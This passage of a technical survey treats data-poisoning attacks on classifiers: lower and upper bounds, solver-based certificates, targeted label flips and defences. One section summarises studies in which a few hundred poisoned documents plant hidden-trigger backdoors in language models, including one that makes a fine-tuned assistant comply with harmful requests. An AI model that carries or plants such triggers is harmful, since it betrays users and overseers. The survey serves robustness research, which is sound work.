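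The formula uses a loss, but a defender usually cares about the error rate. Under the hinge loss, each misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so the error rate can't exceed the average loss. To make the model misclassify 10% of the clean points, an attacker has to raise the average hinge loss on those points to at least 0.1. Under the logistic loss, each misclassified point has a loss of at least log 2, about 0.693.

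On the line, any negative weight misclassifies every point, so D is 1. The comparison weight +1 has zero loss on the clean data, and its largest loss on any point the filter admits is 6. The formula therefore gives a minimum of 167 poisoned points, while the true minimum is 200. If the filter admits only inputs between −1 and 1, the formula gives 500, and the true minimum is 1,000.

The formula is a weaker version of the comparison-model bound. That bound divides by the most that v's loss can exceed the target's at one point, while the formula divides by v's full loss, ignoring the target's. Including the target's loss closes the gap in the example. The weight −0.1 has a clean deficit of 1,100 against +1. On a poison point at −5, +1 has loss 6 and −0.1 has loss 0.5, so the minimum is again 1,100 divided by 5.5, or 200. The minimum is also 200 for every other weight between 0 and −0.2, and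 higher for weights below −0.2. With many features, however, the difference in loss depends on the target, so the calculation again requires a search over all bad models.

Suya and colleagues (2023) bound the damage in another way, using how far the admissible inputs extend along the model's weight vector.

### When the poison's own loss counts as damage

Counting the poison's loss doesn't restrict an attacker who wants to raise the combined loss. Attackers can have this goal with learned indexes, which are database indexes that predict where a key sits in a sorted list. A simple version fits a straight line from each key to its rank, then searches near the predicted position. An attacker who adds keys can make the line fit badly and slow down the search. Each added key also raises the rank of every larger key by one, so the poison changes the labels of clean points. The stationarity bounds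 don't cover this case because they hold the clean gradients fixed.

In *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) measure damage by the mean squared error on all keys, including the poison. To get a ceiling on this damage, they let the attacker repeat keys and, as in the 2017 ceiling, choose the poison after the learner has set the slope of the line. They prove that, for a fixed positive slope, the worst attack puts all the added keys at one existing key or splits them between the smallest and the largest. This leaves roughly as many arrangements to check as there are keys. In their tests, the two fastest ways of computing the ceiling took at most 0.003 seconds.

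The standard attack is greedy. It repeatedly adds whichever key raises the error most. Its inventors found that it matched an exhaustive search on every dataset they tried. Sato and colleagues prove that each step is optimal on its own but show that the sequence may not be. For example, when the attacker can add two keys to 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, the greedy attack picks 12 and then 10, but adding 37 and 38 raises the error more.

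Greedy attacks are close to the limit on most data. Across 3,000 cases with 1,000 clean keys each, the ceiling on an attack's error averaged 1.03 times the greedy attack's error and never exceeded 1.25 times. In cases with 50 clean keys and at most five added ones, where the exact optimum can be computed, the greedy attack's error was at least 93.3% of the optimum, and the ceiling was at most 9.2% above the optimum. The gap between the greedy attack and the ceiling was larger in some tests with other dataset sizes, and in one case the greedy attack's error was 64% of the ceiling. Most of the ceiling's excess over the optimum comes from reversing the order when keys are sparse and from allowing repeated keys when they are dense.

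The paper suggests using the ceiling to set a quota. If an index can tolerate a tenfold increase in squared error, the operator can calculate how many new keys it can accept before the ceiling passes that level. The quota may be small, because 4% poison was enough for a tenfold increase in some of the paper's tests.

### Searching for the worst attack on logistic regression

Maximising the clean loss directly removes the poison's own loss from the ceiling, but this problem is not convex. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) rewrite it in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* so that a general-purpose solver can bound the answer. Their attacker adds a fixed number of points with prescribed labels, half from each class, and chooses their features between 0 and 1. The learner minimises the sum of the logistic losses and a penalty of λ‖w‖².

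The awkward part of the stationarity condition is the factor c = 1/(1 + exp(m)) in each point's gradient, −c × s. The researchers instead let c be any number between 0 and 1 and use the inequality

log(1 + exp(−m)) + c log c + (1 − c) log(1 − c) + c × m ≥ 0,

which is an equality only when c has the correct value. They add up the left sides over all points. The products c × m would make the sum non-convex, but taking the inner product of the stationarity condition with w shows that they add up to 2λ‖w‖². Replacing them leaves a convex expression. Requiring it to be at most zero makes every inequality an equality, so every c is correct.

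For poison points, the stationarity condition also multiplies c by the unknown input x. Treating c × x as a single unknown makes the condition linear. The only remaining non-convex part is one equation per poison point, which links c, the margin and the weights.

The solver, SCIP, handles these equations by splitting the ranges of the unknowns into smaller and smaller boxes and bounding the products within each. As it runs, it keeps a ceiling on the clean loss, called a dual bound, and usually has a working attack. If the attack's clean loss reaches that ceiling, the attack is optimal. The researchers ran four versions of the problem on eight datasets at four budgets, and none of the 128 runs proved an attack optimal within its one-hour limit.

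The table shows the best results when the poison is about 5% of the clean training data. The last column divides the ceiling by log 2, the smallest loss a misclassified point can have.

| Dataset | Clean points | Poison points | Highest clean loss found | Ceiling | Gap | Mistakes the ceiling allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 205 | 10 | 45.6 | 73.8 | 62.0% | 106 |
| Smarket (share prices) | 375 | 19 | 262.0 | 272.9 | 4.2% | all 375 |
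| Forensic glass | 64 | 3 | 33.4 | 36.4 | 9.0% | 52 |
| College | 234 | 12 | 102.5 | 126.1 | 23.1% | 181 |
| OJ (juice brands) | 321 | 16 | 150.4 | 180.4 | 19.9% | 260 |
| Banknote | 412 | 21 | 210.0 | 248.6 | 18.4% | 358 |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 106 | 5 | 52.9 | 62.5 | 18.3% | 90 |
| Spambase | 1,380 | 69 | 913.0 | 967.4 | 6.0% | all 1,380 |

A small gap in loss is a poor guide to accuracy. On Smarket, the ceiling on loss is only 4.2% above the best attack, yet it would allow a mistake on every training point. The clean model is right only about half the time, so its loss is already high. On Biopsy, the ceiling allows mistakes on about half the training points, but the attacks lowered test accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points. On Spambase, when the budget rose from 5% to 20%, the clean loss after the attacks rose from about 908 to 998, but the drop in accuracy stayed at 26 or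 27 percentage points.

On Biopsy, given the prescribed labels, the smallest number of poisoned points that can raise the total clean loss to 75 is between 11 and 41. Ten points cannot raise the loss above 73.8, and the researchers found a 41-point attack that raises it to 78.8. This range depends on the solver's numerical accuracy, and some versions of the problem exclude values of c extremely close to 0 or 1.

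At a 20% budget, the gaps were larger on every dataset, but the new formulation still improved the ceilings considerably. When SCIP worked on the original stationarity condition, its ceilings never beat those from a formula that needs no solver. The trained model's total loss can't exceed that of the zero model, which has a loss of log 2 on every point, so the formula subtracts the least loss that the poison can have from the zero model's total to get a ceiling on the clean loss. The new formulation beat this formula in all 32 combinations of dataset and budget, and on Biopsy it cut the gap at a 5% budget from 227% to 62%.

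Even after extra calculations to narrow the solver's ranges, c for a poison point could be almost anything between 0 and 1. Using fewer poison locations would make the search smaller, but Costa and colleagues point out that the two-location theorem does not justify using fewer here, because it doesn't preserve the prescribed whole number of points in each class.

Finding an attack is much easier than proving that no better one exists. A local search with five random starts took less than a second on average on every dataset except Spambase, where it took 8 to 68 seconds. The attacks it found on Banknote lowered accuracy by up to 29 percentage points.

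### Following every training step

These ceilings assume that training reaches the minimum of its objective. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* instead describes a run of gradient descent step by step. One optimisation problem contains the attacker's changes to existing data, each weight update and the final predictions on the test points. It can maximise the number of test mistakes rather than the loss. As with SCIP, any solution is a working attack and any dual bound is a ceiling.

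The method is limited to small problems. The experiments use a single linear layer and at most 320 training points. One dataset, Halfmoons, has two interlocking crescents of points, with 100 for training and 40 for testing. The attacker flips labels, and the solver had an hour for each limit on the number of flips. It proved an attack optimal only for fewer than six flips. For six or more, it returned a valid upper bound that may be higher than the true maximum.

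Trying every combination of label flips soon becomes impractical, because there are about 3.9 million ways to flip four labels out of 100, 75 million ways to flip five and 1.2 billion ways to flip six. When the budget is about four flips or fewer, the program's local search can retrain on every combination and so prove that its attack is optimal. Earlier methods that bound each training step separately could not guarantee any test accuracy above 0% on any of the datasets in the paper.

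Each certificate applies to one set of initial weights and one order of the training data. If the learner reshuffles the data, a different attack may be the worst, and the certificate no longer holds.

### Changing a single prediction

Some attackers care about one test point, such as their own loan application. Many models would give them the answer they want, so the number of changes they need is again a minimum over all of those models. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* defines robustness as the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and gives the test point the desired label. This equals the fewest mistakes on the original training data made by any linear classifier that gives the test point that label.

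The paper proves that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete. The proof translates a known hard problem, vertex cover, which asks for the fewest vertices of a network that touch every edge:

- Each vertex becomes a training point with label −1 and a feature of its own.
- Each edge becomes a training point with label +1, which has the features of its two vertices plus one feature shared by all edges.
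- The test point has only the shared feature, and the attacker wants it labelled −1.

That answer requires the shared feature to count against the positive class. An edge can then stay positive only if at least one of its vertices counts as positive, which requires the attacker to change that vertex's label. Changing an edge's label never reduces the number of changes, because the attacker could change the label of one of its vertices instead. The fewest label changes therefore correspond to the smallest vertex cover.

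For larger datasets, the researchers compute a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they split the training data into parts, find the exact minimum number of mistakes for each part and add up the results. This sum can't exceed the true minimum, because the best classifier for the whole dataset makes at least the minimum number of mistakes on each part. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test point with the desired label, train a classifier and count its mistakes on the original data.

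The averages over test points are often far apart:

| Dataset | Training points | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.79 |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111.21 | 3,548.16 |
| Emotion in text, BERT features | 11,678 | 560.45 | 2,153.26 |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87.19 | 2,542.06 |

Splitting the data weakens the lower bound a lot, because a linear classifier can usually match any labels on a part with fewer points than features, and that part then adds nothing to the sum. The bound also varies widely between test points, which an average doesn't show. On the census data, the median lower bound is 0, but for 5% of the test points it exceeds 500. In the digit data, only two label changes are needed to get one image of a 0 classified as a 4.

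The definition covers every learner that fits its training labels perfectly, but many learners make some training errors. On the thousand points, suppose the attacker wants a new input at x = 2 labelled −1, and the classifier may have an offset. Any line that gives this answer misclassifies at least 500 training points, so the robustness is 500. Yet an SVM with a very weak regulariser gives the same answer after 251 changes, because once most labels at x = 1 are negative, it misclassifies the remaining 249 points there.

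An estimate of how many poisoned points an attack needs can also be too low for a particular learner. When the researchers changed the labels behind their upper bounds and retrained the model, the test point got the desired label in 17% of cases on the digits and in nearly all cases on a set of tweets.

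## Do the limits carry over to neural networks and language models?

The exact thresholds above are for two-class linear models. Lu and colleagues extended them to classifiers with more classes and to neural networks. In both cases the threshold is still a lower bound on the poison ratio needed to give a target zero training gradient, but exceeding it no longer guarantees that a working poison set exists.

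### More than two classes

A linear classifier with c classes has one weight vector per class and scores each class by the inner product of its vector with the input. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. With two classes, it is the logistic loss.

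The threshold again comes from taking the inner product of the stationarity condition with the target's weights. Suppose the labelled class of a poison point leads every other class by a score of t. The point then offsets

(c − 1) × t / (eᵗ + c − 1).

This is largest when (t − 1) × eᵗ = c − 1, and its largest value is W((c − 1)/e), where W is Lambert's function. Lu and colleagues prove that no other pattern of scores offsets more. The poison ratio must therefore be at least

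τ(c) = max(⟨w, g⟩ / W((c − 1)/e), 0),

where w now stands for all the weights together.

| Classes | Most that one poison point can offset | τ(c) as a share of the two-class value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.10 | about 1/4 |
| 200 | 3.15 | about 1/11 |
| 100,000 | 8.39 | about 1/30 |

The last row roughly matches the scale of a language model, which chooses each word or word fragment from a large vocabulary. In this comparison, each prediction counts as one training point.

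The constant cannot be smaller, but the condition is incomplete. With ten classes, the full condition is a ten-by-ten table of equations, and τ(c) uses only the sum of the ten on the diagonal. Poison that satisfies this summed equation may not satisfy the others, so the true minimum can be well above τ(c). Lu and colleagues note that other combinations of the equations also give valid conditions and might give a better bound, but they report only τ.

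### What changes in a network

A typical classification network computes features from the input and passes them to a final linear layer. Lu and colleagues apply the threshold to that layer, using the features that the target network computes for the clean data. Meeting the threshold is necessary because the whole network's gradient cannot be zero if the last layer's gradients cannot cancel.

Cancelling the last layer's gradient isn't enough, because the same poison points must also cancel the gradients of every earlier layer. In ResNet-18, a common image network, the last layer has only about 5,000 of the roughly 11 million weights when there are ten classes. The poison's features must also come from real inputs, and some combinations of features may not correspond to any image.

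Repeating the calculation for another layer doesn't always change the threshold. Some networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and have no offsets. In these networks, doubling the weights of any one layer doubles all the scores. The inner product of a layer's weights with their gradient is therefore the same for every layer, and so is the threshold.

Training may not arrive at the target even when all the gradients cancel. If we replace the weight w with a product a × b in the example of the thousand points on a line with the squared loss, we get a tiny two-layer network. The slope for each weight is a multiple of the other weight, so at a = b = 0 both slopes are zero on any dataset. By the definition of reachable, the model at a = b = 0 counts as reachable without any poison, although it gives every input a score of zero. Yet gradient descent on the clean data, with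 small steps, goes from almost any starting point to a × b = 1, which classifies every point correctly.

Many learners stop after a fixed number of steps, before the gradient reaches zero, so the threshold doesn't apply to the model they return.

It also does not apply if training diverges. In three of four runs, Bouaziz and colleagues reduced an image network's accuracy to that of random guessing, using only valid images as poison and limiting them to 1% of each batch. Their attacker is unusually powerful because it sees the current weights and makes new poison at every step. The attack worked against plain stochastic gradient descent but failed against Adam, a widely used training method that rescales the updates. With Adam, the poison slowed training and lowered accuracy somewhat.

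*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* gives limits that don't depend on a zero gradient. The method keeps an interval for each weight and, at every training step, widens it to include every update that permitted poison could cause. No permitted poison can make that training run reach a target outside the final intervals. The intervals may be much too wide, partly because the method assumes a different worst set of poison points for each weight. If the attacker can add arbitrary points, the learner must also clip the gradients, which caps how much any one point can contribute.

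### Tests on image classifiers

In their 2023 experiments, Lu and colleagues made harmful targets by directly altering the weights of trained models. They then used Gradient Canceling to look for poison images that would produce each target, and retrained each model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes).

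The table gives drops in test accuracy in percentage points. Lu and colleagues used the two-class constant for τ. The proven values come from dividing by the factors for ten and 200 classes.

| Model | Loss from altering the weights | τ, two-class constant | τ, proven | Loss at 3% poison | Loss at 10% | Loss at 100% | Loss at two-class τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.87 | 1.15 | 0.29 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 |
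| Three-layer network, MNIST | 20.03 | 2.48 | 0.63 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.78 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 1.29 | 0.33 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 1.08 | 0.10 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 |

At the two-class τ, the attack did almost as much damage as altering the weights directly. On ResNet-18, for example, it lowered accuracy by 19.98 points, compared with 21.69 for direct alteration. By this measure, the targets require about as many poison points as clean ones, or more.

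The proven minimum is much lower, at 10% to 63% of the clean data. The results for the three-layer network support Lu and colleagues' preference for the two-class value as a guide to their attack. At a poison ratio of 1, which is above the network's proven threshold of 0.63, the attack caused only 12.05 of the target's 20.03 points of damage, compared with 19.05 at a ratio of 2.48. However, the attack may have failed to find a better poison set at the lower ratio. The TGDA attack on ten digits needed less poison than the two-class value, so it is better to treat that value as a rule of thumb for Gradient Canceling.

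### Large losses far below the threshold

The results at small ratios matter more for anyone defending a real system. Logistic regression on MNIST lost 22.97 points with 3% poison and 63.83 with 10%. The 63.83-point loss is 90% of the target's damage, achieved with less than a tenth of the poison required by the two-class threshold. ResNet-18 lost 13.73 points at 3%, nearly two thirds of its target's damage.

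The amounts of poison in these results are below even the proven thresholds, so training can't have reached the target models. It produced other models that were also bad but needed less poison. A high threshold for one harmful model is therefore weak evidence that a learner is safe.

Lu and colleagues also ran the attack on targets with all the weights halved. For logistic regression, halving the weights leaves every prediction unchanged and lowers the two-class threshold τ from 1.15 to 0.54. With the halved target, 3% poison lowered accuracy by 44.11 points instead of 22.97. At a ratio of 1, accuracy fell by 79.55 points, more than the 70.87-point drop the target itself would cause. The retrained model therefore again differed from the target, even though the ratio was above the threshold.

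The poison in these tests could have pixel values outside the normal range. Clipping those values to the range of the clean images reduced the loss for logistic regression from about 23 points to 11.28 at 3% poison, and from 63.83 to 26.77 at 10%. For the convolutional network at 10%, the loss fell from 20.10 to 12.50. As in the linear examples, a smaller admissible set can make the attack much weaker at the same poisoning ratio.

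### Two defences

Lu and colleagues tested several defences on MNIST. One of them, Sever, removes the training points whose gradients stand out most along the direction in which the gradients vary most. At 3% poison, it cut the loss for logistic regression from 22.79 points to 12.81. At 10%, it cut the loss only from 63.83 to 59.79. It also recovered only 1.62 points from the clipped attack at 3%, although that attack was weaker. Two other defences, one based on influence estimates and one on randomly altered training images, mostly recovered less than one point.

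Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training data into many parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a vote. With 0.8% poison and 1,200 parts, the loss fell from 8.25 points to 4.68 for logistic regression and from 2.77 to 1.66 for the convolutional network.

However, splitting the data also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. The convolutional network's clean accuracy fell from 99.13% to 95.53%. The reported losses under attack appear to be measured from this lower figure, since otherwise the poisoned ensemble would be more accurate than the clean one. If so, the defended network scored about 93.9% under attack and the undefended one about 96.4%. The defence did help logistic regression, which scored about 86.7% under attack with it and 84.1% without it.

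### Training only the last layer

Many developers take a feature extractor trained by someone else and train only a linear layer on top of it. Much of the theory for linear models then applies, because the features are fixed and the cross-entropy loss is convex in the weights being trained. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks on this last layer when the extractor is trustworthy.

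They classified CIFAR-10 images using one extractor trained on the same images without labels and another trained on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. With 1,500 poison images, or 3% of the clean data, the losses in percentage points were:

| What the attacker adds | CIFAR-10 extractor | ImageNet extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Poison features, inserted directly | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Images without limits | 29.54 | 39.35 |
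| Images that must stay similar to clean ones | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Similar images, chosen to match poison features | 14.37 | 33.45 |

Inserting poisoned features directly did almost as much damage as altering the last layer's weights, so an attacker who controls the features can make the last layer very harmful with 3% poison. A real attacker usually has to supply images instead. Without limits on their values, the poison images had values about 100 times larger than those of clean images and looked like noise, so a simple filter could catch them.

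The last row comes from a more careful search that first finds harmful features and then looks for images that produce them. It recovered much of the damage, so the small losses in the row above were due partly to a weak search and partly to the limits on the images. A stricter similarity requirement cut the losses from 14.37 to 6.30 points and from 33.45 to 21.53. Even with some similarity requirement, about 10% of the poison images for the ImageNet extractor had abnormal values. Any proof that such a system is safe would have to determine which features acceptable images can produce, which the threshold for unrestricted features leaves out.

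### A fixed number of documents for a hidden trigger

Language models have drawn attention to a different attack, the backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger training sets weaken such an attack.

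They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained half of these models on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, and the largest of these used more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison was meant to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

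The same pattern appeared with another backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German. Souly and colleagues continued the training of an existing model and varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. When they put more poisoned samples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. A bound based on stationarity can't capture this, because the bound depends on which points are in the training set and not on their order.

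They also found the pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a later study of fine-tuning, likewise describes small numbers of poisoned examples as often determining whether an attack succeeds.

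The count of 250 is for one simple behaviour, and more complex behaviours may take more poisoned points. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training.

### When one point is enough

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned point can sometimes install a backdoor. The simplest case is a linear model and a direction that the clean data never use, such as a pixel that is always black. The poisoned point lies in that direction, and the trigger adds a multiple of the direction to a test input.

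For example, suppose each of the thousand points on a line gets a second feature that is always zero in clean data, and the model is trained with the hinge loss, summed over the points, with λ = 1. Training on the clean data returns the weights (1, 0). If an attacker adds one point at (0, 2) with label +1, training returns (1, 0.5), because a second weight of 0.5 gives the new point a margin of exactly 1. Every clean input keeps the same score, but adding 4 to the second feature of an input at −1 raises its score from −1 to 1 and flips the prediction.

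For a linear classifier, the point's length in an unused direction must exceed 1/√C, where C is the weight on each point's loss. This threshold is √λ in the notation used here. It doesn't depend on the number of clean points if λ is fixed, but it grows with the square root of the dataset's size if C_R is fixed instead.

If the clean data do use the direction, the proof still needs only one point, but the point has to be longer. Let R be the largest length of a clean input and k a cap on the cosine of the angle between the poison point and any clean input. The length must then exceed

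½ × (n × k × R + √(n² × k² × R² + 4/C)).

The required length of the poison point grows roughly in proportion to the number of clean points n. A random direction in a space with many features is nearly perpendicular to most data, which keeps k small. The attacker thus uses fewer points by making one point larger, and a limit on input size can rule this out. In the paper's experiments, points much shorter than the proof requires were often enough. On three of the seven datasets, including CIFAR-10, the poison point was no longer than the longest clean input.

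The proof also covers ReLU networks with several layers, but only if the layers are very wide and have no offsets, and the weights stay close to their random starting values. It shows that the network learns the poison point at some stage of training, but the backdoor works afterwards only if the finished network still gives that point the attacker's label.

### Why the lower bounds still hold

Neither result contradicts the lower bounds, because those bounds depend on how much worse the target does on the clean data. In the two-feature example, the backdoored model (1, 0.5) and the clean model both have zero loss on every clean point, so the backdoored model is worse only by its extra regulariser, which is 1/8. If the second feature can't exceed 2 in size, one poison point can offset a deficit of at most 1. The comparison-model bound is therefore 1/8 of a point, which rounds up to one, and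 it would be the same with a million clean points.

For the target −1 on the original line, by contrast, every clean point adds to the deficit. With the hinge loss, 1,000 clean points require at least 1,000 poison points, and a million require at least a million. It therefore makes sense to measure this kind of damage by the ratio of poison to clean points, and to use a count for a backdoor that the clean data hardly constrain.

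The same reasoning probably explains much of the result for language models. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to correct what the model does after the trigger. This is only an analogy, because language models are not linear and their training need not end at a zero gradient. The German backdoor also weakened slowly, which suggests that clean text has some effect on it.

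The figure of 250 documents therefore does not measure how much poison it takes to make a language model worse on ordinary text. Souly and colleagues wanted the model to behave normally without the trigger, and in their fine-tuning tests the poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without poison.

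## Why are some datasets hard to poison even without a defence?

The same amount of poison can do much more damage on some datasets than on others. In 2023, Suya and colleagues ran four attacks on linear SVMs with 3% poison and no defence. The best attack raised the error by 2.4 percentage points on MNIST 1–7, 2.7 on MNIST 6–9, 3.2 on Adult, 7.9 on Dogfish and 31.9 on the Enron spam dataset. The pattern was similar for logistic regression, where the error rose by 1.8 points on MNIST 1–7 and 33.1 on Enron.

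The researchers call an attack effective if it adds more error than the poison ratio, here 3%. By that rule, no attack was effective on the two MNIST pairs, while the added error on Adult was just above 3%.

The Dogfish figure can mislead because it covers training images as well as test images. The best attack raised the test error from 0.8% to 31.8%, but the training error only from 0.1% to 6.5%. The attacker could see the test images, and Dogfish has more features than training images, so the poison could exploit peculiarities of those test images. The error on new photographs would probably be between 6.5% and 31.8%.

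Either MNIST 1–7 is hard to poison or there is a stronger attack than these four. The four attacks did similar damage on most datasets, which is weak evidence that they are close to the most damage possible. The evidence is weak because three of them start from target models made with the same label-flipping method, so they may share the same weakness.

### The best possible attack

Suya and colleagues define the optimal attack in two settings. In the first, the learner trains on a sample of N clean points plus the poison, and the optimal attack is the admissible set of at most εN poison points that gives the trained model the highest error on the distribution the clean data come from. In the second, the learner trains on that whole distribution instead of a sample, and the attacker chooses a distribution of poison and a ratio of poison to clean data of at most ε. The second setting is easier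 to analyse because the result does not depend on which sample was drawn.

Their Theorem 4.3 connects the two. With high probability, the errors caused by the two optimal attacks differ by at most

2ρ × √(e/κ).

Here e limits how far a model's average loss on a sample can be from its average loss on the distribution, κ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards, and ρ limits how fast the error rate changes as the weights change. For a linear learner with a bounded hinge loss, e shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the bound on the gap takes about 16 times as much data.

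By Theorem 4.5, an attacker can always do the maximum damage by using the whole poison budget if the clean points are admissible. Suppose the best attack on 1,000 clean points uses only 10 poison points, but the budget is 30. The attacker can fill the other 20 places with points in the same proportions as the 1,010 already there. Every model's average loss stays the same, so training returns the same model. The theorem also holds when a filter rejects some clean points, provided that the class of models is convex and that, for each model, there is some admissible data whose average gradient at that model is zero.

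An optimal attack therefore never gets weaker as the ratio rises. On Enron, several of the four attacks did less damage at some higher ratios than at lower ones, so they can't have been optimal there.

### Two bell curves on a line

The optimal attack can be solved exactly in one simple case. Half the clean inputs have label −1 and follow a normal distribution with mean −m and standard deviation 1. The other half have label +1 and follow the same distribution, but with mean m. The model has an offset b, which can take any value, and a weight w, which can only be +1 or −1. It is trained to minimise the hinge loss without a regulariser. Poison inputs can lie anywhere between −u and u, with either label.

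Theorem 5.3 shows that the attacker needs only two kinds of poison point, u with label −1 and −u with label +1. This is because a point's hinge loss changes with the offset at a rate of −1, 0 or +1, however far away the point is. Moving a poison point out to the nearer extreme, u or −u, can keep this rate the same while increasing the loss of the model with weight +1. If the rate is 0, the attacker can replace the point with an even split between the two extremes, whose rates cancel. The model with weight −1 classifies both extremes correctly with margins above 1, so its loss on them is zero.

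The attack then takes one of two forms. If the interval is wide enough, the attacker splits the poison evenly and flips the sign of the weight. Take m = 1 and a ratio of 3%. On the clean data, the average hinge loss is 0.399 for weight +1 and 2.008 for weight −1, both with zero offset. Each poison point costs the first model 1 + u and the second nothing. The sign flips once

0.399 + 0.03 × (1 + u) > 2.008,

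which happens at u = 52.7. For m = 3, the clean losses are 0.008 and 4.000, and the flip needs u = 132.1.

If the interval is too narrow for a flip, the attacker puts all the poisoned points at one extreme and shifts the boundary. How far it shifts does not depend on u, because a poisoned point pulls equally hard on the offset at any distance.

| | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Error without poison | 15.9% | 0.13% |
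| Smallest u that allows a flip at 3% poison | 52.7 | 132.1 |
| Error after a flip | 84.1% | 99.9% |
| Shift of the boundary when no flip is possible | 0.075 | 0.496 |
| Error added by the shift | 0.07 points | 0.18 points |

Almost all the clean inputs lie between −4 and 4 for m = 1 and between −7 and 7 for m = 3. A check that rejects inputs far outside the normal range would therefore prevent an attack with a poison ratio of 3% from flipping the sign. With u = 6, flipping it takes a ratio of 23% for m = 1 and 57% for m = 3.

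Wider separation makes the flip harder, but in this example the shift adds more error for m = 3 than for m = 1. When the classes are far apart, few clean points have margins near 1, so the clean data does little to keep the boundary from moving. Suya and colleagues suggest, by contrast, that a larger separation relative to the spread also makes it harder to raise the error by moving the boundary. The total error is still much lower for m = 3.

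The restriction to weights of +1 and −1 matters more. It prevents the attacker from shrinking the weight, which was the easiest way to produce a bad model in the earlier examples. If the weight can take any value, an even split of the poison flips the weight's sign once ε × u exceeds m, because the poison's signed inputs then outweigh the clean ones. At 3% poison, the flip needs u above 33.3 for m = 1 and above 100 for m = 3, compared with 52.7 and 132.1 under the restriction.

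The researchers tested both versions on simulated data, with 10,000 training points and class means of −10 and 0. When they rescaled the learned weights to length 1, the error after the attack fell as the separation between the classes grew relative to their spread. The theorem's attack did about as much damage as the best of the known attacks. When they left the weights free, a wide enough interval made every dataset they tried more vulnerable, and the error rose gradually as u grew. The extreme points first shrank the weight, which brought the clean classes' scores closer together, so a small shift of the boundary then caused many mistakes.

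### A ceiling for any dataset

For data with many features, Suya and colleagues have no exact solution and prove an upper bound on the error instead. With the hinge loss, their Theorem 5.7 becomes

error after any attack ≤ (average clean loss of the clean model) + ε × (1 + projected constraint size).

The projected constraint size is the difference between the highest and lowest values of w·x over all admissible inputs, where w is the clean model's weight vector. The proof follows the min-max argument of Steinhardt and colleagues, with the clean model as the comparison model. The proof also assumes that the clean boundary passes through the admissible range, though the theorem doesn't state this condition. Without it, a poison point could lie further on the wrong side of the boundary than the projected constraint size allows.

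This ceiling can be far above the true maximum. In the example with m = 3 and u = 6, the projected size is 12, so the formula gives 0.008 + 0.03 × 13, or about 40%, while the exact maximum is 0.32%. Part of the excess comes from using 12 as the worst poison point's distance from the boundary, when that distance is only 6. Correcting it lowers the ceiling to about 22%. Most of the remaining excess is the poison's own loss, which does no harm to test points.

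On real data, the researchers searched for the comparison model with the lowest ceiling. At 3% poison, the approximate ceilings were 20.1% error for MNIST 1–7 and 34.9% for Dogfish, while the best known attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. The MNIST 1–7 ceiling therefore does not rule out an attack that adds about eight times as much error as the best known one.

The lower bounds from the 2020 paper don't prove that MNIST 1–7 resists poisoning without a defence either, because each covers only one model and another equally bad model might need fewer poison points. The evidence for this claim therefore comes from experiments and the analogy with the one-dimensional case.

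### Separation, spread and room for poison

The one-dimensional solution and the ceiling both suggest what to measure in a real dataset. Suya and colleagues compute the score w·x for each input, using the clean model's weights, and then take three quantities:

- Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- Spread is the standard deviation of the scores within the classes.
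- Constraint size is the range of scores that admissible inputs can have.

A large separation and a small spread tend to give the clean model a low loss, which lowers the first term of the ceiling. A small constraint size lowers the second term. Doubling the weights doubles all three quantities without changing any prediction, so the researchers compare ratios. The table gives their results for linear SVMs, computed on the test points that the clean model classifies correctly.

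| Dataset | Clean error | Error added by 3% poison | Separation / spread | Separation / constraint size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
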